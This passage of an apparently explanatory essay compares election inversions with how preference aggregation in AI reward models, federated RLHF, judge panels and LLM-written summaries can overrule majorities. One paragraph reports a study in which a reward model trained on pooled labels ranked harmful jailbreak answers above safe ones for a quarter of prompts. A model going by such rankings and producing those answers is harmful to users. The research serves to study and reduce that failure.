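| 2000 | Bush, 271 | Gore, 267 | 50.3% |
| 2016 | Trump, 305 | Clinton, 233 | 51.1% |

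The 2016 figures come from Miller (2021), in *The 2016 and 2020 Presidential Elections in Historical and Theoretical Perspective*, and the rest from the 2011 study of inversions. Both sources treat every state as winner-take-all and ignore electors who broke their pledges, so the last two rows differ slightly from the official counts. Tilden was the only one of the four losers to win more than half of all votes, including those for minor parties. A commission settled that election by voting along party lines to award all 20 disputed electoral votes to Hayes.

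Some lists of inverted elections, such as the one by Feix and colleagues, include 1824, which Miller calls a misclassification. Andrew Jackson led John Quincy Adams in both popular and electoral votes, so the electoral vote did not invert the popular vote. Adams became president because no candidate had a majority of electors and the House of Representatives then elected him.

The 1960 election is harder to classify. John F. Kennedy won by less than 0.2 percentage points nationally, and many of the Democratic votes in Alabama went to electors who opposed Kennedy. If those votes don't count as Kennedy's, Richard Nixon won the popular vote.

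The largest inversion is a hypothetical version of the 1860 election, which Abraham Lincoln won with 39.8% of the vote against three main opponents. Miller calculates that Lincoln would still have won, by 169 electors to 134, if all three opponents' votes had gone to a single candidate. Lincoln carried most of the free states by modest margins, while the opposition won the slave states almost unanimously, which is close to the extreme pattern behind the 25%–75% rule.

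Four of the 49 presidential elections from 1828 to 2020 were inverted (8%). All four were among the 13 elections with a popular-vote margin of three points or less, a rate of 31% for those close elections. In 2024, Donald Trump won both the popular and the electoral vote.

### Simulating elections that never happened

Four cases are too few to show whether inversions are flukes. Geruso, Spears and Talesara (2019), in *Inversions in US Presidential Elections*, therefore simulated elections that could have happened. Their general model of a party's result in each state is

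state result = state's usual result + national swing + swing shared by similar states + state's own swing

The swings are random, and the researchers estimated their typical size from real results. Some versions leave out the third term, while others use it to make states in the same region, or with similar populations, move together. Each simulated election draws new swings, adds up the national vote and awards the electors state by state. The researchers simulated 100,000 elections for each version and made separate estimates for periods in which the parties and their regional support were fairly stable.

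| Period | Inversion rate when the popular margin is within one point |
|---|---|
| 1836–1852 | 39% |
| 1872–1888 | 44% |
| 1916–1932 | 40% |
| 1936–1956 | 43% |
| 1988–2016 | 42% |

The inversion rate for elections decided by less than one point barely changes over time, even though the number of states doubled, women and Black Americans gained the vote, and the parties swapped regions. The historical record is consistent with this rate. Six elections from 1836 to 2016 were that close, and two of them were inversions, or three if 1960 counts. The coin-toss models' rate of one in five is lower because it averages over all the margins those models produce, not just the narrowest.

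Only eight elections took place from 1988 to 2016, so nobody can be sure which version of the model is right. Geruso and colleagues tried 109 versions for recent decades. They changed how closely states move together, drew results from past elections instead of using a formula, and left out the years that had produced inversions. When the popular vote was within one point, the lowest inversion rate in any version was 40%, and the median was 43%.

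Some of this agreement follows from the arithmetic. In the main modern version, a Republican who falls just short of half the popular vote still wins the presidency about 65% of the time, and one who gets just over half loses about 35% of the time. These two inversion rates average 50%. Any model in which a few extra votes nationally only slightly change a candidate's chances will also give a rate near 50% for an almost tied popular vote. The rate's slow fall as the margin grows is more informative. The rate is 35% for all elections within two points, and a Democrat who leads by three points, or about four million votes, still loses about 15% of the time.

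### Parliaments and a French council

Britain and Canada elect their parliaments from single-member districts, as New Zealand did until the 1990s. The party with the most seats usually governs, so these are also two-tier elections, and Miller finds that they produce inversions at least as often as the Electoral College does.

| Election | Party with more votes | Party with more seats |
|---|---|---|
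| Britain, 1929 | Conservatives: 38.1%, 260 seats | Labour: 37.1%, 287 seats |
| Britain, 1951 | Labour: 48.8%, 295 seats | Conservatives: 48.0%, 321 seats |
| Britain, February 1974 | Conservatives: 37.9%, 297 seats | Labour: 37.2%, 301 seats |
| New Zealand, 1978 | Labour: 40.4%, 40 seats | National: 39.8%, 51 seats |
| New Zealand, 1981 | Labour: 39.0%, 43 seats | National: 38.8%, 47 seats |
| Canada, 1979 | Liberals: 40%, 114 seats | Progressive Conservatives: 36%, 136 seats |

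Sources differ slightly on some of these figures but agree on which party was ahead. The 1951 seat counts are from Feix and colleagues, whose Conservative total appears to include allied candidates. Miller gives 302 seats for the Conservatives and 297 for Labour. The Canadian figures are from Geruso and colleagues. Miller also lists Canada's 2019 election and the 2012 election for the US House of Representatives as inversions.

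No party in the table won more than half of the votes, so the voters overruled in these elections were the largest group but not a majority. Smaller parties also complicate the explanation, because a party can win a district with a third of the vote if its opponents split the rest. Miller warned in *Election Inversions and the U.S. Electoral College* (2010) that the two-party analysis isn't adequate for present-day Britain and Canada.

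Dividing seats in proportion to votes makes inversions smaller but doesn't rule them out. *Election Inversions under Proportional Representation* finds examples in Israel and the Netherlands, where a party can gain an advantage because seats must be rounded to whole numbers.

Feix and colleagues found a larger gap in local government. After the 2001 elections in 18 towns around Caen, in northern France, left-wing parties had 54.3% of the votes but 26 of the 70 seats, or 37%, on the council that the towns share. The side that won a town took all of that town's seats. The city of Caen had 26 seats, and the right won them all with 58% of the votes cast for either side. If the two sides had divided those 26 seats in proportion to their votes, the left would have had 37 seats on the council, a majority.

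But the town-by-town figures cast some doubt on the 54%. The right received no votes in eight towns, presumably because it had no candidates there, and the left received none in one. In the nine towns where both sides received votes, the right led by about 28,400 to 24,300. The left's overall lead therefore came from towns where right-wing voters had nobody to support. We don't know how they would have voted, so we can't tell whether the council really inverted the area's preferences.

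### Two elections in 2026

In the most recent US House election, Democrats led the national vote and won a majority of seats, so it was not an inversion. They won at least 59% of the 435 seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). Political Wire's *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote* (2026) reported their 13.5-point lead from the Cook Political Report's tally, with more than 116 million votes counted.

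Quebec's provincial election of October 5 is a less clear case. The pro-independence Parti Québécois won enough seats to form a government but fewer than the 64 needed for a majority (The Canadian Press, *Five takeways from Quebec election as Parti Québécois forms minority government*, 2026). *Parti Québécois win with record-low vote share revives calls for electoral reform* (Shingler, 2026) reports that the party's vote share was the lowest ever for a winning party. *La Presse* put it at 28%.

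The PQ won with 28% of the vote. The result is an inversion only if another party received more votes, and early reports don't settle whether one did. Roberge (2026), in *Résultats des élections du 5 octobre 2026*, calculated an index of the gap between parties' shares of votes and seats. The index was 17.8, close to the average of 18.7 since 1867 and well below the 2022 figure of almost 26. The analysis had not yet covered reversals of the popular vote.

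There was still a reversal among the lower-placed parties. One party won no seats despite receiving more votes than Québec solidaire, which won some, according to Prime à l'urne's *Distorsions électorales et journalisme de données* (2026). Miller calls a reversal between two losing candidates in 1860 "inconsequential" because it didn't affect who won. But in a parliament where no party has a majority, such a reversal can affect which parties the government needs to bargain with.

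### Measuring an election's risk

An election that didn't produce an inversion may still have come close. To measure the risk, Miller adds or subtracts the same number of percentage points from a party's vote share in every state and recalculates the electors. In 1988, the Democrat Michael Dukakis lost with 46.1% of the two-party vote. Raising his share to 50% this way would have given him only 252 electors, and he would have needed 50.08% to win. Between 50% and 50.08%, a range Miller calls the inversion interval, Dukakis would have won the popular vote but lost the presidency.

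In 2000 the interval was about 0.27 points wide, and Gore's 50.267% fell just inside it. The 2000 election was an inversion mainly because it was so close. In 2016 the interval was unusually wide, at 1.53 points, and Clinton's 51.1% was well inside it. The interval was similar in 2020, but Joe Biden's 52.3% was above it.

The interval's average width across two-candidate elections from 1828 to 2008 was 0.76 points. The Democratic vote share had a standard deviation of about 6.2 points. Together, these figures imply that roughly 5% of elections should land inside the interval. Geruso and colleagues use a quite different method and get a similar result, 5.9%, from a version of their simulation covering 1964 to 2016.

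Miller then separates two causes of the interval. Apportionment effects arise when states' electors aren't proportional to the votes cast there. Distribution effects come from a more efficient spread of one candidate's votes. The separation takes three steps:

1. Calculate the actual inversion interval.
2. Give every state electors in exact proportion to its votes, using fractions if necessary, and calculate the interval again. Whatever remains is due to distribution.
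3. Subtract the second interval from the first. The difference is due to apportionment.

For 1988, distribution accounts for 0.05 points and apportionment for the other 0.03. Both figures include a little rounding, because electors change sides a whole state at a time. Miller's worked example gives −0.05 and 0.13 instead, apparently because of a sign error.

The distribution and apportionment effects usually work against each other. Between 1908 and 1944, Democrats won the South by enormous margins, which wasted Democratic votes and helped Republicans. But few people voted there, so each Southern elector represented fewer votes, which helped Democrats. The distribution effect was generally larger. In the hypothetical 1860 contest, it was large enough for Lincoln to win even though apportionment favoured the South.

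### Which causes matter most

The extra electors of small states, which many people blame for inversions, hardly affect how often they occur in Geruso and colleagues' modern simulation. Wyoming has more than three times as many electors per person as California, but removing the two Senate-based electors from every state lowered the inversion rate only from 42.4% to 41.6% when the popular vote was within one point. The change did make inversions less favourable to Republicans.

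The two electors each state gets for its senators can still decide a particular election. Miller finds that without them, Gore would have won in 2000 with 225 of 436 electors, and Tilden would have won in 1876. Cleveland would still have lost in 1888, and Woodrow Wilson would have lost in 1916 despite winning the popular vote. Even perfect apportionment would leave the historical total at four inversions, according to Miller's 2021 analysis, because it corrects the 2000 result but creates a new inversion in 1916.

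Differences in turnout matter because a state receives electors for all its residents, including children, non-citizens and people who don't vote. In 2016, votes equaled 29% of the population in Texas and 55% in New Hampshire. After the Civil War, Southern states received electors for their Black residents while preventing them from voting, so each white voter controlled a larger share of an elector. In 1888, votes equaled 7% of the population in South Carolina and 26% in Colorado. Geruso and colleagues find that this gave an advantage to Democrats, who controlled the South. In their simulations for 1872–1888, a Democrat who narrowly lost the popular vote won the presidency 60% of the time, although both actual inversions in the period favored Republicans.

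Allocating each state's electors in proportion to its votes would address the uneven spread of votes, since a candidate with 49% in a state would get about 49% of its electors instead of none. For 2016, Miller estimates that this would have cut the inversion interval from 1.5 points to 0.5 and given Clinton a narrow majority of about 272 electors. Proportional allocation is less reliable when other distortions remain. In the 1872–1888 simulations, it increased the Democratic advantage because winner-take-all had been offsetting some of the effect of voter suppression.

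Geruso and colleagues also simulated a combination of reforms in which they divided electors proportionally, removed the Senate-based ones and enlarged the House to as many as 10,000 seats, so that rounding hardly mattered. In elections with a popular-vote margin within one point, the inversion rate still stayed at or above about 10%. The remaining inversions came from turnout and from population changes since the last census. In these simulations, the researchers assumed that everyone would vote the same way under the new rules. When they allowed for changes in which states were competitive, the reformed systems tended to produce somewhat more inversions.

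### Deliberate boundary drawing

Gerrymandering means drawing district boundaries to favour one side, usually by packing many of the opponent's supporters into a few districts and spreading the rest across districts where they narrowly lose. This deliberately creates a distribution effect. Gerrymandering has almost no influence on the Electoral College because state borders are fixed, but state governments redraw congressional districts, normally once a decade.

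Miller recalculates the 2016 result under a plan that awards most electors by congressional district. Clinton would have won 248 electors instead of 233, but the inversion interval would have doubled, from 1.5 to 3.0 points. A Democrat would have needed 53% of the two-party vote to win. Miller says this is presumably because Republicans drew many of the districts in their favour after the 2010 census.

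The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gerrymandering, though. Democratic voters are concentrated in cities, so even districts drawn without political aims could waste many of their votes. Separating the effect of gerrymandering from that of geography would require comparing the real map with many neutral ones, much as the earlier joke-rating experiment compared the worst grouping with typical ones.

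### What carries over to AI feedback

When panels that judge AI replies report only their verdicts, close splits and clustered opinion can cause inversions, just as they do among states. Weighting each panel by the number of people who voted in it does not rule out inversions, because clustered opinion can still cause them, as in Miller's results under perfect apportionment.

Uneven turnout can also distort AI feedback. If a company weights each region by its population, but few people in one region respond, each of them has more influence than a respondent elsewhere. The Caen council case is a reason to also check whether everyone had the same options. If they didn't, totals from different groups aren't comparable, and a reply can look popular because some annotators never saw its strongest rival.

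Other features of elections apply less well to AI feedback. Geruso and colleagues note that, in theory, competition between two parties pushes elections towards a near-tie, because each adjusts its positions to attract more voters. Chatbot replies don't change in response to the last vote, although two replies from the same model may be so similar that people divide almost evenly between them. Parties also focus their efforts on the states most likely to change the result, which has no direct equivalent in annotation unless someone is trying to manipulate it.

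Most states also keep their political leanings from one election to the next, so researchers can estimate an inversion rate for a whole period. In AI feedback, annotator pools change between projects and every prompt brings a new pair of replies, so a panel that leans towards A on one question may have no consistent leaning on the next. The 40% rate therefore can't be used as an estimate there, even for close comparisons.

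The United States has had few inversions partly because it has held only about 50 presidential elections since 1828, whereas a preference dataset can contain thousands of comparisons. If panels decided 10,000 comparisons and only 2% were inverted, 200 labels would favour the reply that most people had rejected.

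## Annotator pools, group rewards and reward models

A preference goes through several steps between an annotator and a trained model, and each step can erase its margin. The annotator turns a weak or strong feeling into a choice, the developer turns one or more choices into a label, and training turns many labels into a score for each reply. In some pipelines, groups also compute scores before a central server combines them. A pipeline works like the Electoral College if it drops each group's margin before combining the groups' results. A pipeline that keeps the margins only takes an average, but an average can also overrule a majority.

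### Three ways to label the same opinions

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. The colours can stand for three replies to the same prompt.

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | Red, green, blue |
| 3 | Blue, red, green |

Blue is the first choice of three people out of five and beats each of the other colours 3–2. Red beats green 5–0.

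Suppose a developer keeps the full vote shares, in which 40% of people prefer red to blue, 100% prefer red to green and 60% prefer blue to green. The Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these shares are 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. Red comes first, and the scores imply that 58% of people prefer it to blue, although only 40% do.

If the developer instead keeps only the majority's choice in each pair, the labels are blue over red, blue over green, and red over green, so blue comes first.

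The cheapest policy is to ask one person, chosen at random for each pair, so the result depends on chance. Red always beats green, but blue wins each of its two comparisons 60% of the time. Red comes first 40% of the time and blue 36%. In the other 24%, red beats green, green beats blue and blue beats red, so all three get the same score. If one random person judged all three pairs, blue would come first 60% of the time.

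Majority labels look best here, but they have a weakness that appears only across several prompts. A reward model computes scores from features of the text, so prompts with nearly identical features get nearly identical scores. Suppose three prompts are so similar that the model must give a short reply the same lead over a long one in all three. Five annotators judge each prompt, and the short reply wins 3–2, wins 3–2 and loses 0–5, the same pattern in which six votes beat nine earlier. The prompts act as the groups and the reward model as the second tier. As with the panels' verdicts and tallies, training on majority labels puts the short reply ahead, while training on vote shares puts it behind.

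Single labels avoid this inversion in large datasets. Each label records only one of the five opinions, but it doesn't systematically favour either side, so over thousands of similar prompts the labels average out to the vote shares. For the same reason, red would eventually come first in the colour example.

| Label policy | What a label keeps | Colour example | Similar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
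| One random annotator | One vote | Red first 40%, blue first 36%, tie 24% | Follows the direct majority if there are many prompts |
| Majority label | The winner | Blue first | Can invert |
| Vote share | The full split | Red first | Follows the direct majority |

### Why pooled comparisons give a Borda ranking

Red's win under vote shares follows from the way developers fit the scores. Let s(a,b) be the share of people who prefer reply a to reply b, and let q(a,b) be the share that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from their scores. Training looks for the scores that minimise

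loss = − Σ [s(a,b) ln q(a,b) + s(b,a) ln q(b,a)]

where the sum covers every pair. The loss is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong winner, because ln q falls without limit as q approaches zero.

If a's score rises slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the sum of q(a,b) − s(a,b) over all of a's rivals. At the minimum this sum must be zero, so for every reply a

Σ s(a,b) = Σ q(a,b)

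The left side is a's actual support summed over its rivals, and the right side is its predicted support summed the same way. Red's actual support is 100% against green and 40% against blue, or 1.4 in total. The fitted scores predict 82% and 58%, which also add up to 1.4, although each prediction is off by 18 points.

If reply a scores above reply c, the formula predicts more support for a than for c against every third reply, and more than half of the votes for a against c. Reply a therefore has the higher predicted total. Since predicted and actual totals are equal, the scores rank the replies by their average actual support. This is the same order as the Borda count, which here gives red seven points, blue six and green two.

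Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this result for RLHF with annotators who disagree. They note that Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) explored similar links between preference learning and the Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each reply any score.

The majority can therefore lose even without any groups, if there are at least three replies. With only red and blue, the same training would put blue 0.41 ahead. Adding green changes the result because red beats it 5–0.

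The result also depends on which pairs people see. If annotators compare red with blue twice as often as they compare the other pairs, red and blue tie, and any higher frequency puts blue ahead. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, study three types of annotator, who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. If the types are equally common, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Even though everyone's opinions stay the same, a dataset without comparisons of A and C gives A the top score, while one without comparisons of A and B gives it to B.

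AI leaderboards have a similar problem, with tasks in place of voters. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares two ways of ranking models. Mean win rate is the share of rivals a model beats on each task, averaged across tasks. The pairwise majority count takes two models at a time and counts the tasks on which one ranks at least as high as the other. If five tasks ranked three models as the five people ranked the colours, red would have the highest mean win rate, at 70% to blue's 60%, but blue would beat both rivals on a majority of tasks. Removing green would put blue ahead under both methods.

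Pooling also hides which criterion annotators used. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half.

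They also trained models that output a range of possible scores for each reply, which preserves some of the disagreement in the data. Judging replies by the low end of that range reduced the failure rate to 13% in the best version. That version picked the more helpful reply 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

### When the majority's choice returns

A reply that beats every other reply head to head is called a Condorcet winner. Blue is one, but the Borda ranking did not put it first. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove that ordinary reward training ranks a Condorcet winner first if each comparison has a single label. The Condorcet winner then wins all of its comparisons, so no label lowers its score.

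The guarantee also holds if several annotators judge each comparison and the developer trains on their majority label. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many rivals they beat. In the colour example, blue beats two rivals, red beats one and green beats none.

The result for single labels is narrower than it sounds, because the "majority" in each comparison is the one person who answered. Blue beats both rivals among the five people, but three single labels show this only 36% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of current practice largely incidental, since developers use single labels to save money. They suggest majority labels for developers who can afford several annotators. Majority labels would help when one prompt has many candidate replies, but they would also introduce the inversion across similar prompts.

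Some sets of preferences have no Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that this happens only if the majority preferences contain a cycle, as with the three annotator types. A cycle doesn't always prevent a winner, though, because one reply may beat all the others while those others form a cycle.

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle of preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a simple proof. If two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, the scores must put the preferred option in each pair ahead by ln 2, or about 0.69. The three leads should then add up to 3 ln 2, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero.

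They also show that a reward model with more detailed features can make this problem worse. Coarse features lose information by forcing different replies to share a score. Finer features separate those replies but reveal more comparisons that may form cycles. An intermediate level of detail often gave the best overall fit in experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot replies.

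A reward model may also be too simple to represent the majority's ranking. If its score can only rise or fall steadily with a reply's length, it can never rank a medium-length reply above both shorter and longer ones, even if most people prefer the medium length. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that linear reward models, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, can contradict a consistent majority ranking even when annotators compare every pair equally often.

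Larger models don't remove the possibility. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that it remains when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, even with only three voters. Such a model can even rank a reply above one that everybody prefers. They show that a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width can make this second mistake too. Roughly speaking, a model with limited flexibility fits the comparisons that contribute most to the loss at the expense of the others.

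Distributing the comparisons more evenly solves only part of the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, in an idealised setting where comparisons cover all directions in the feature space equally, linear models respect unanimous preferences under suitable assumptions but can still contradict the majority. All the failures are constructed cases, so we can't infer from them how often a commercial reward model goes wrong.

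Developers could also change the training method. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) writes the desired properties as constraints in a linear program, so any solution respects unanimous preferences, consistent majority rankings and Condorcet winners.

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes new loss functions instead, including one meant to imitate the Copeland rule. This loss limits the influence of large score gaps and adds a penalty that keeps scores finite. The paper proves that the loss favours the majority's choice in any single pair, but with three replies, vote margins can still affect the ranking. In the colour example, a weak penalty puts blue first, while a strong enough one ranks the colours by total margin and puts red first again.

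### Groups that score replies themselves

Some pipelines have explicit groups. Federated learning trains a shared model while each participant keeps its data private. In the federated version of RLHF studied here, each round has four steps:

1. A central server's language model answers a batch of questions and sends the answers to every group.
2. Each group scores the answers against its own members' preferences.
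3. The groups return the scores but not the underlying data.
4. The server combines the scores into one reward per answer and updates the model.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) tested four rules for the last step. They used Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, and 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's global surveys, with each country as a group. In one task the model predicted the share of people who would choose each option, and in the other it ranked the options. Each country's score measured how well the result matched the answers that a small neural network called PluralLLM predicted for that country.

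The server used the average of the countries' scores, the lowest score, the highest score or an adaptive combination. The adaptive rule gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far:

weight of group g = e^((1 − h_g)/0.1) / (sum of the same expression over all groups)

Here h_g is a running average of the group's past scores. A group whose average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight. When all the groups have similar scores, the server returns to a plain average.

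The choice of rule had little effect on how well the model predicted shares. On the ranking task, with the training reward that performed best overall, the adaptive rule had the highest average score (0.61, compared with 0.58 for plain averaging). But the worst-off country scored slightly lower under the adaptive rule (0.45) than under plain averaging (0.47). The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-country score, but its results table lists that figure as the average.

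A later study by the same team, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), provides stronger evidence for adaptive weights. It tested a revised version on three models and added OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions with demographic groups instead of countries. The table shows the ranking score of the worst-off group. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking of four options scores 0.25 on average.

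| Survey and model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA | APPA's gain over average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global, Gemma-2-2B | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 | 28% |
| Global, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 | 17% |
| Global, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 | 22% |
| US, Gemma-2-2B | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 | 2% |
| US, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 6% |
| US, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 | 10% |

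The paper's headline gain of "up to 28%" appears in the first row. It is so large partly because training with the average rule made the worst-off country's result worse. APPA improved on the original Gemma model's score of 0.434 by only 6%. Gains over averaging were also smaller when the models predicted shares on the global survey, at about 4% for Gemma and Llama and 15% for Qwen.

PluralLLM's predictions were the target in both training and testing, so the scores measure agreement with predicted opinions, which may differ from what people in each group think.

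### Can group rewards invert a majority?

In the ranking task, they can. Each country turns its predicted shares into a ranking before scoring the model's answer, which discards the margins. Suppose 51%, 51% and 10% of people in three equally large countries prefer option A to option B, like the three panels in the first example. Ranking A first earns a score of 1 from two countries and 0 from the third, for an average of 0.67. Ranking B first earns an average of 0.33. Because the server averages scores based only on each country's ranking, the model learns to put A first even though 63% of people prefer B.

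Predicting shares keeps the margins, but it can still fail. One of the rewards in both studies uses the Wasserstein distance, which for two options is the gap between the predicted share and the country's share. If the model predicts 37% for A, the correct figure for all three countries together, its scores average 0.82. If it predicts 51%, it scores 1, 1 and 0.59, which average 0.86. The average reward is highest when the model predicts the median country's share, so A wins again.

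Other measures of similarity avoid the inversion here. With KL divergence, which the 2025 study also tested, the average reward is highest at 37%, the mean of the three shares. The cosine and Jensen–Shannon measures give slightly different figures but also put B ahead. Having groups send detailed scores is therefore not enough to rule out inversions, because the result also depends on the formula for those scores.

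Adaptive weighting may correct the Wasserstein result, depending on the threshold that triggers it. If the third country kept scoring 0.59 while the others scored 1, its weight would rise to about 60 times theirs and pull the model towards B. But the server uses these weights only when a fairness index falls below the threshold. The index equals 1 when all groups have the same score, and for this question it is 0.95. If the question were typical, APPA's threshold of 0.99 would trigger the adaptive weights, but A would still win under the 2025 version's threshold of 0.9 because the weights would not be used.

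The minimum rule puts B ahead in this example, with a prediction of about 31% for A, halfway between the highest and lowest shares. But it aims to protect the least satisfied group, however small, rather than follow the majority. The average rule has a separate problem, malapportionment, because it gives Australia the same weight as India.

Srewa and colleagues also trained a baseline for APPA on one majority label per question, which discards the margins. This training lowered Gemma's average ranking score on the global survey from 0.461 to 0.339, which they attribute to majority labels fitting minority groups badly. But it raised Llama's score from 0.363 to 0.461 and Qwen's from 0.326 to 0.360, so training on majority labels isn't always worse than not training on the survey.

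### Panels of model judges

Developers who use language models as judges can combine several to reduce individual errors. If the judges vote in panels and a second majority vote combines the panels' verdicts, the procedure is an indirect election. With three panels of three, four of the nine judges can outvote the other five.

The likelihood of an inversion depends on how the developer forms the panels. Judges built from the same underlying model may share its biases, such as favoring long replies. Making one panel per model family would then group similar judges together and produce lopsided panels. Mixing the families across panels would make the panels more alike and inversions rarer. If all nine judges are near-copies of one model, they will nearly always agree and inversions will be rare, but the extra judges will add little information.

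A single panel votes only once, but its majority verdict can become a training label. The reward model then combines that label with others from similar prompts, as it does with human majority labels. Averaging the judges' scores keeps the margins between responses, but gives more influence to judges that use a wider range of scores.

Reporting only verdicts makes less sense for panels of model judges than for countries or companies with private data. The developer usually runs all the judges and already has their individual votes, so counting all nine together takes almost no extra work.

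## Summaries written by language models

A developer can't add up nine judges' paragraphs the way it counts votes, so when people answer a question in their own words, the next tier receives a summary of their views. The summary can include reasons, conditions and suggestions that wouldn't have been on a ballot.

A language model doesn't follow a written rule when it summarises comments, so it may write two different summaries of the same comments. Its summaries aren't guaranteed to meet the conditions in Kenneth May's theorem either. If two people's comments trade places in the input, one of them may get more space in the summary. An extra comment in favour of a view might not make the summary more favourable to that view. The summary depends on which comments the model leaves out, where each comment appears in the input, and how the model words the rest.

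### Jigsaw's pipeline

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has published tools that turn large numbers of free-form answers into a report. In a guide to an earlier version, Jigsaw describes the report as something that participants, facilitators and leaders can use to find clear insights within minutes. The tools were part of a month-long public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, which gathered ideas for the county's 25-year plan. Jigsaw calls them a proof of concept and no longer actively maintains the code. The current version works in five steps:

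1. Google's Gemini model finds the topics that people discussed and the opinions within each topic. It extracts representative quotes and assigns each one to a topic and an opinion.
2. Classifiers score the quotes for qualities such as reasoning, personal stories and curiosity. By default, the report shows the highest-scoring quotes first.
3. The model summarises the quotes behind each opinion.
4. It combines the opinion summaries into a summary of each topic.
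5. It writes an overview from the topic summaries.

An official who reads only the overview is therefore reading a summary of summaries of summaries.

Some answers drop out before the model summarises anything. If an answer fits none of the topics, the model puts it in a category called "Other", which Jigsaw notes is often excluded from final reports. Many of these answers may be irrelevant, but a concern that only three people raise is also unlikely to get its own topic. Whoever publishes the report can also hide topics or opinions by listing them in a settings file.

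Later steps can lose the number of people who held each opinion. Suppose 400 people want more buses and 30 want fewer. Each opinion gets its own summary in step 3. If the model receives only those two summaries in step 4, it can't determine which opinion was more common. Jigsaw doesn't mention counts in its description of the summarising steps. Along with the overview, the interactive report gives readers sample quotes and a chart of topics or opinions. The opinion summaries go into a separate file, which Jigsaw recommends for debugging or building a more detailed report.

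In the earlier version, people also voted on one another's statements. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, the software used these votes to select statements for the report's sections on common ground and differences of opinion, ignoring any statement with fewer than 20 votes. But the overview, which a busy reader would see first, didn't draw on those sections. It relied on themes that the model found in the text of the statements, without using the votes. A label such as "Arts and Culture (17%)" gave the share of statements about a topic, which shows how much people discussed it, not how many agreed.

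### Minority views in DeliberationBank

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested how well summaries cover individual people's views. They collected 3,000 written answers from people in the United States, 300 for each of ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance and how people would change the tipping system. Five language models wrote 750 summaries from samples of these answers. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then judged a summary, including how well it reflected their perspective. The researchers call the combined dataset DeliberationBank.

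They then trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They used it to score summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' overall averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.62. Scores improved as a model received more comments, then levelled off at about 100 comments.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new answers to each of two questions and asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. All the models covered the self-described minority less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on the question about tariffs and about 0.02 on the question about how AI had changed people's lives. On the human raters' five-point scale, 0.08 equals about 0.6 points and 0.02 equals less than 0.2. The larger gap is about as large as the difference in overall score between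 the best and worst of the 18 models.

A second test covered all ten questions. The researchers used software to find comments whose text was unlike the others, instead of asking people whether they were in a minority. The average gap was 0.036 and was similar for every model. When the researchers picked comments at random, the average gap was 0.001.

These measurements depend on a judge that is itself a model. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. That was better than the general-purpose models tested as judges, but it leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. On two questions outside its training data, the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. The minority tests used questions from the training data, so 0.48 is the relevant figure for them.

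Averaging over many comments removes the judge's random errors but not its systematic ones. If the judge has trouble recognising an unusually worded opinion in a summary, it will report a gap even when the summary covers that opinion. This matters especially for the second test, which selected comments because their text was unusual.

A gap isn't necessarily unfair, either. If 10% of people hold a view and it gets 10% of the summary, those people will find less of their thinking there than the other 90% will, but a majority verdict would have left their view out entirely. The study didn't test whether summaries mislead readers about which view is more common, which matters more for an inversion. The models were told not to mention the number of comments and to use percentages for any statistics, but none of the four ratings measured whether those percentages matched a count.

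The paper's introduction lists sensitivity to the order of comments as a finding, but its appendix reports no consistent effect. In the appendix's test, two models summarised the first 500 or all 1,000 comments on each of two questions, and coverage didn't rise or fall steadily with a comment's place in the list.

### Parliamentary debates summarised in stages

Order mattered much more when Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. The debates contained 1,242 speeches, or about 25 each. The researchers compared three procedures:

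- **No extra stage:** the model reads all the speeches and writes the summary.
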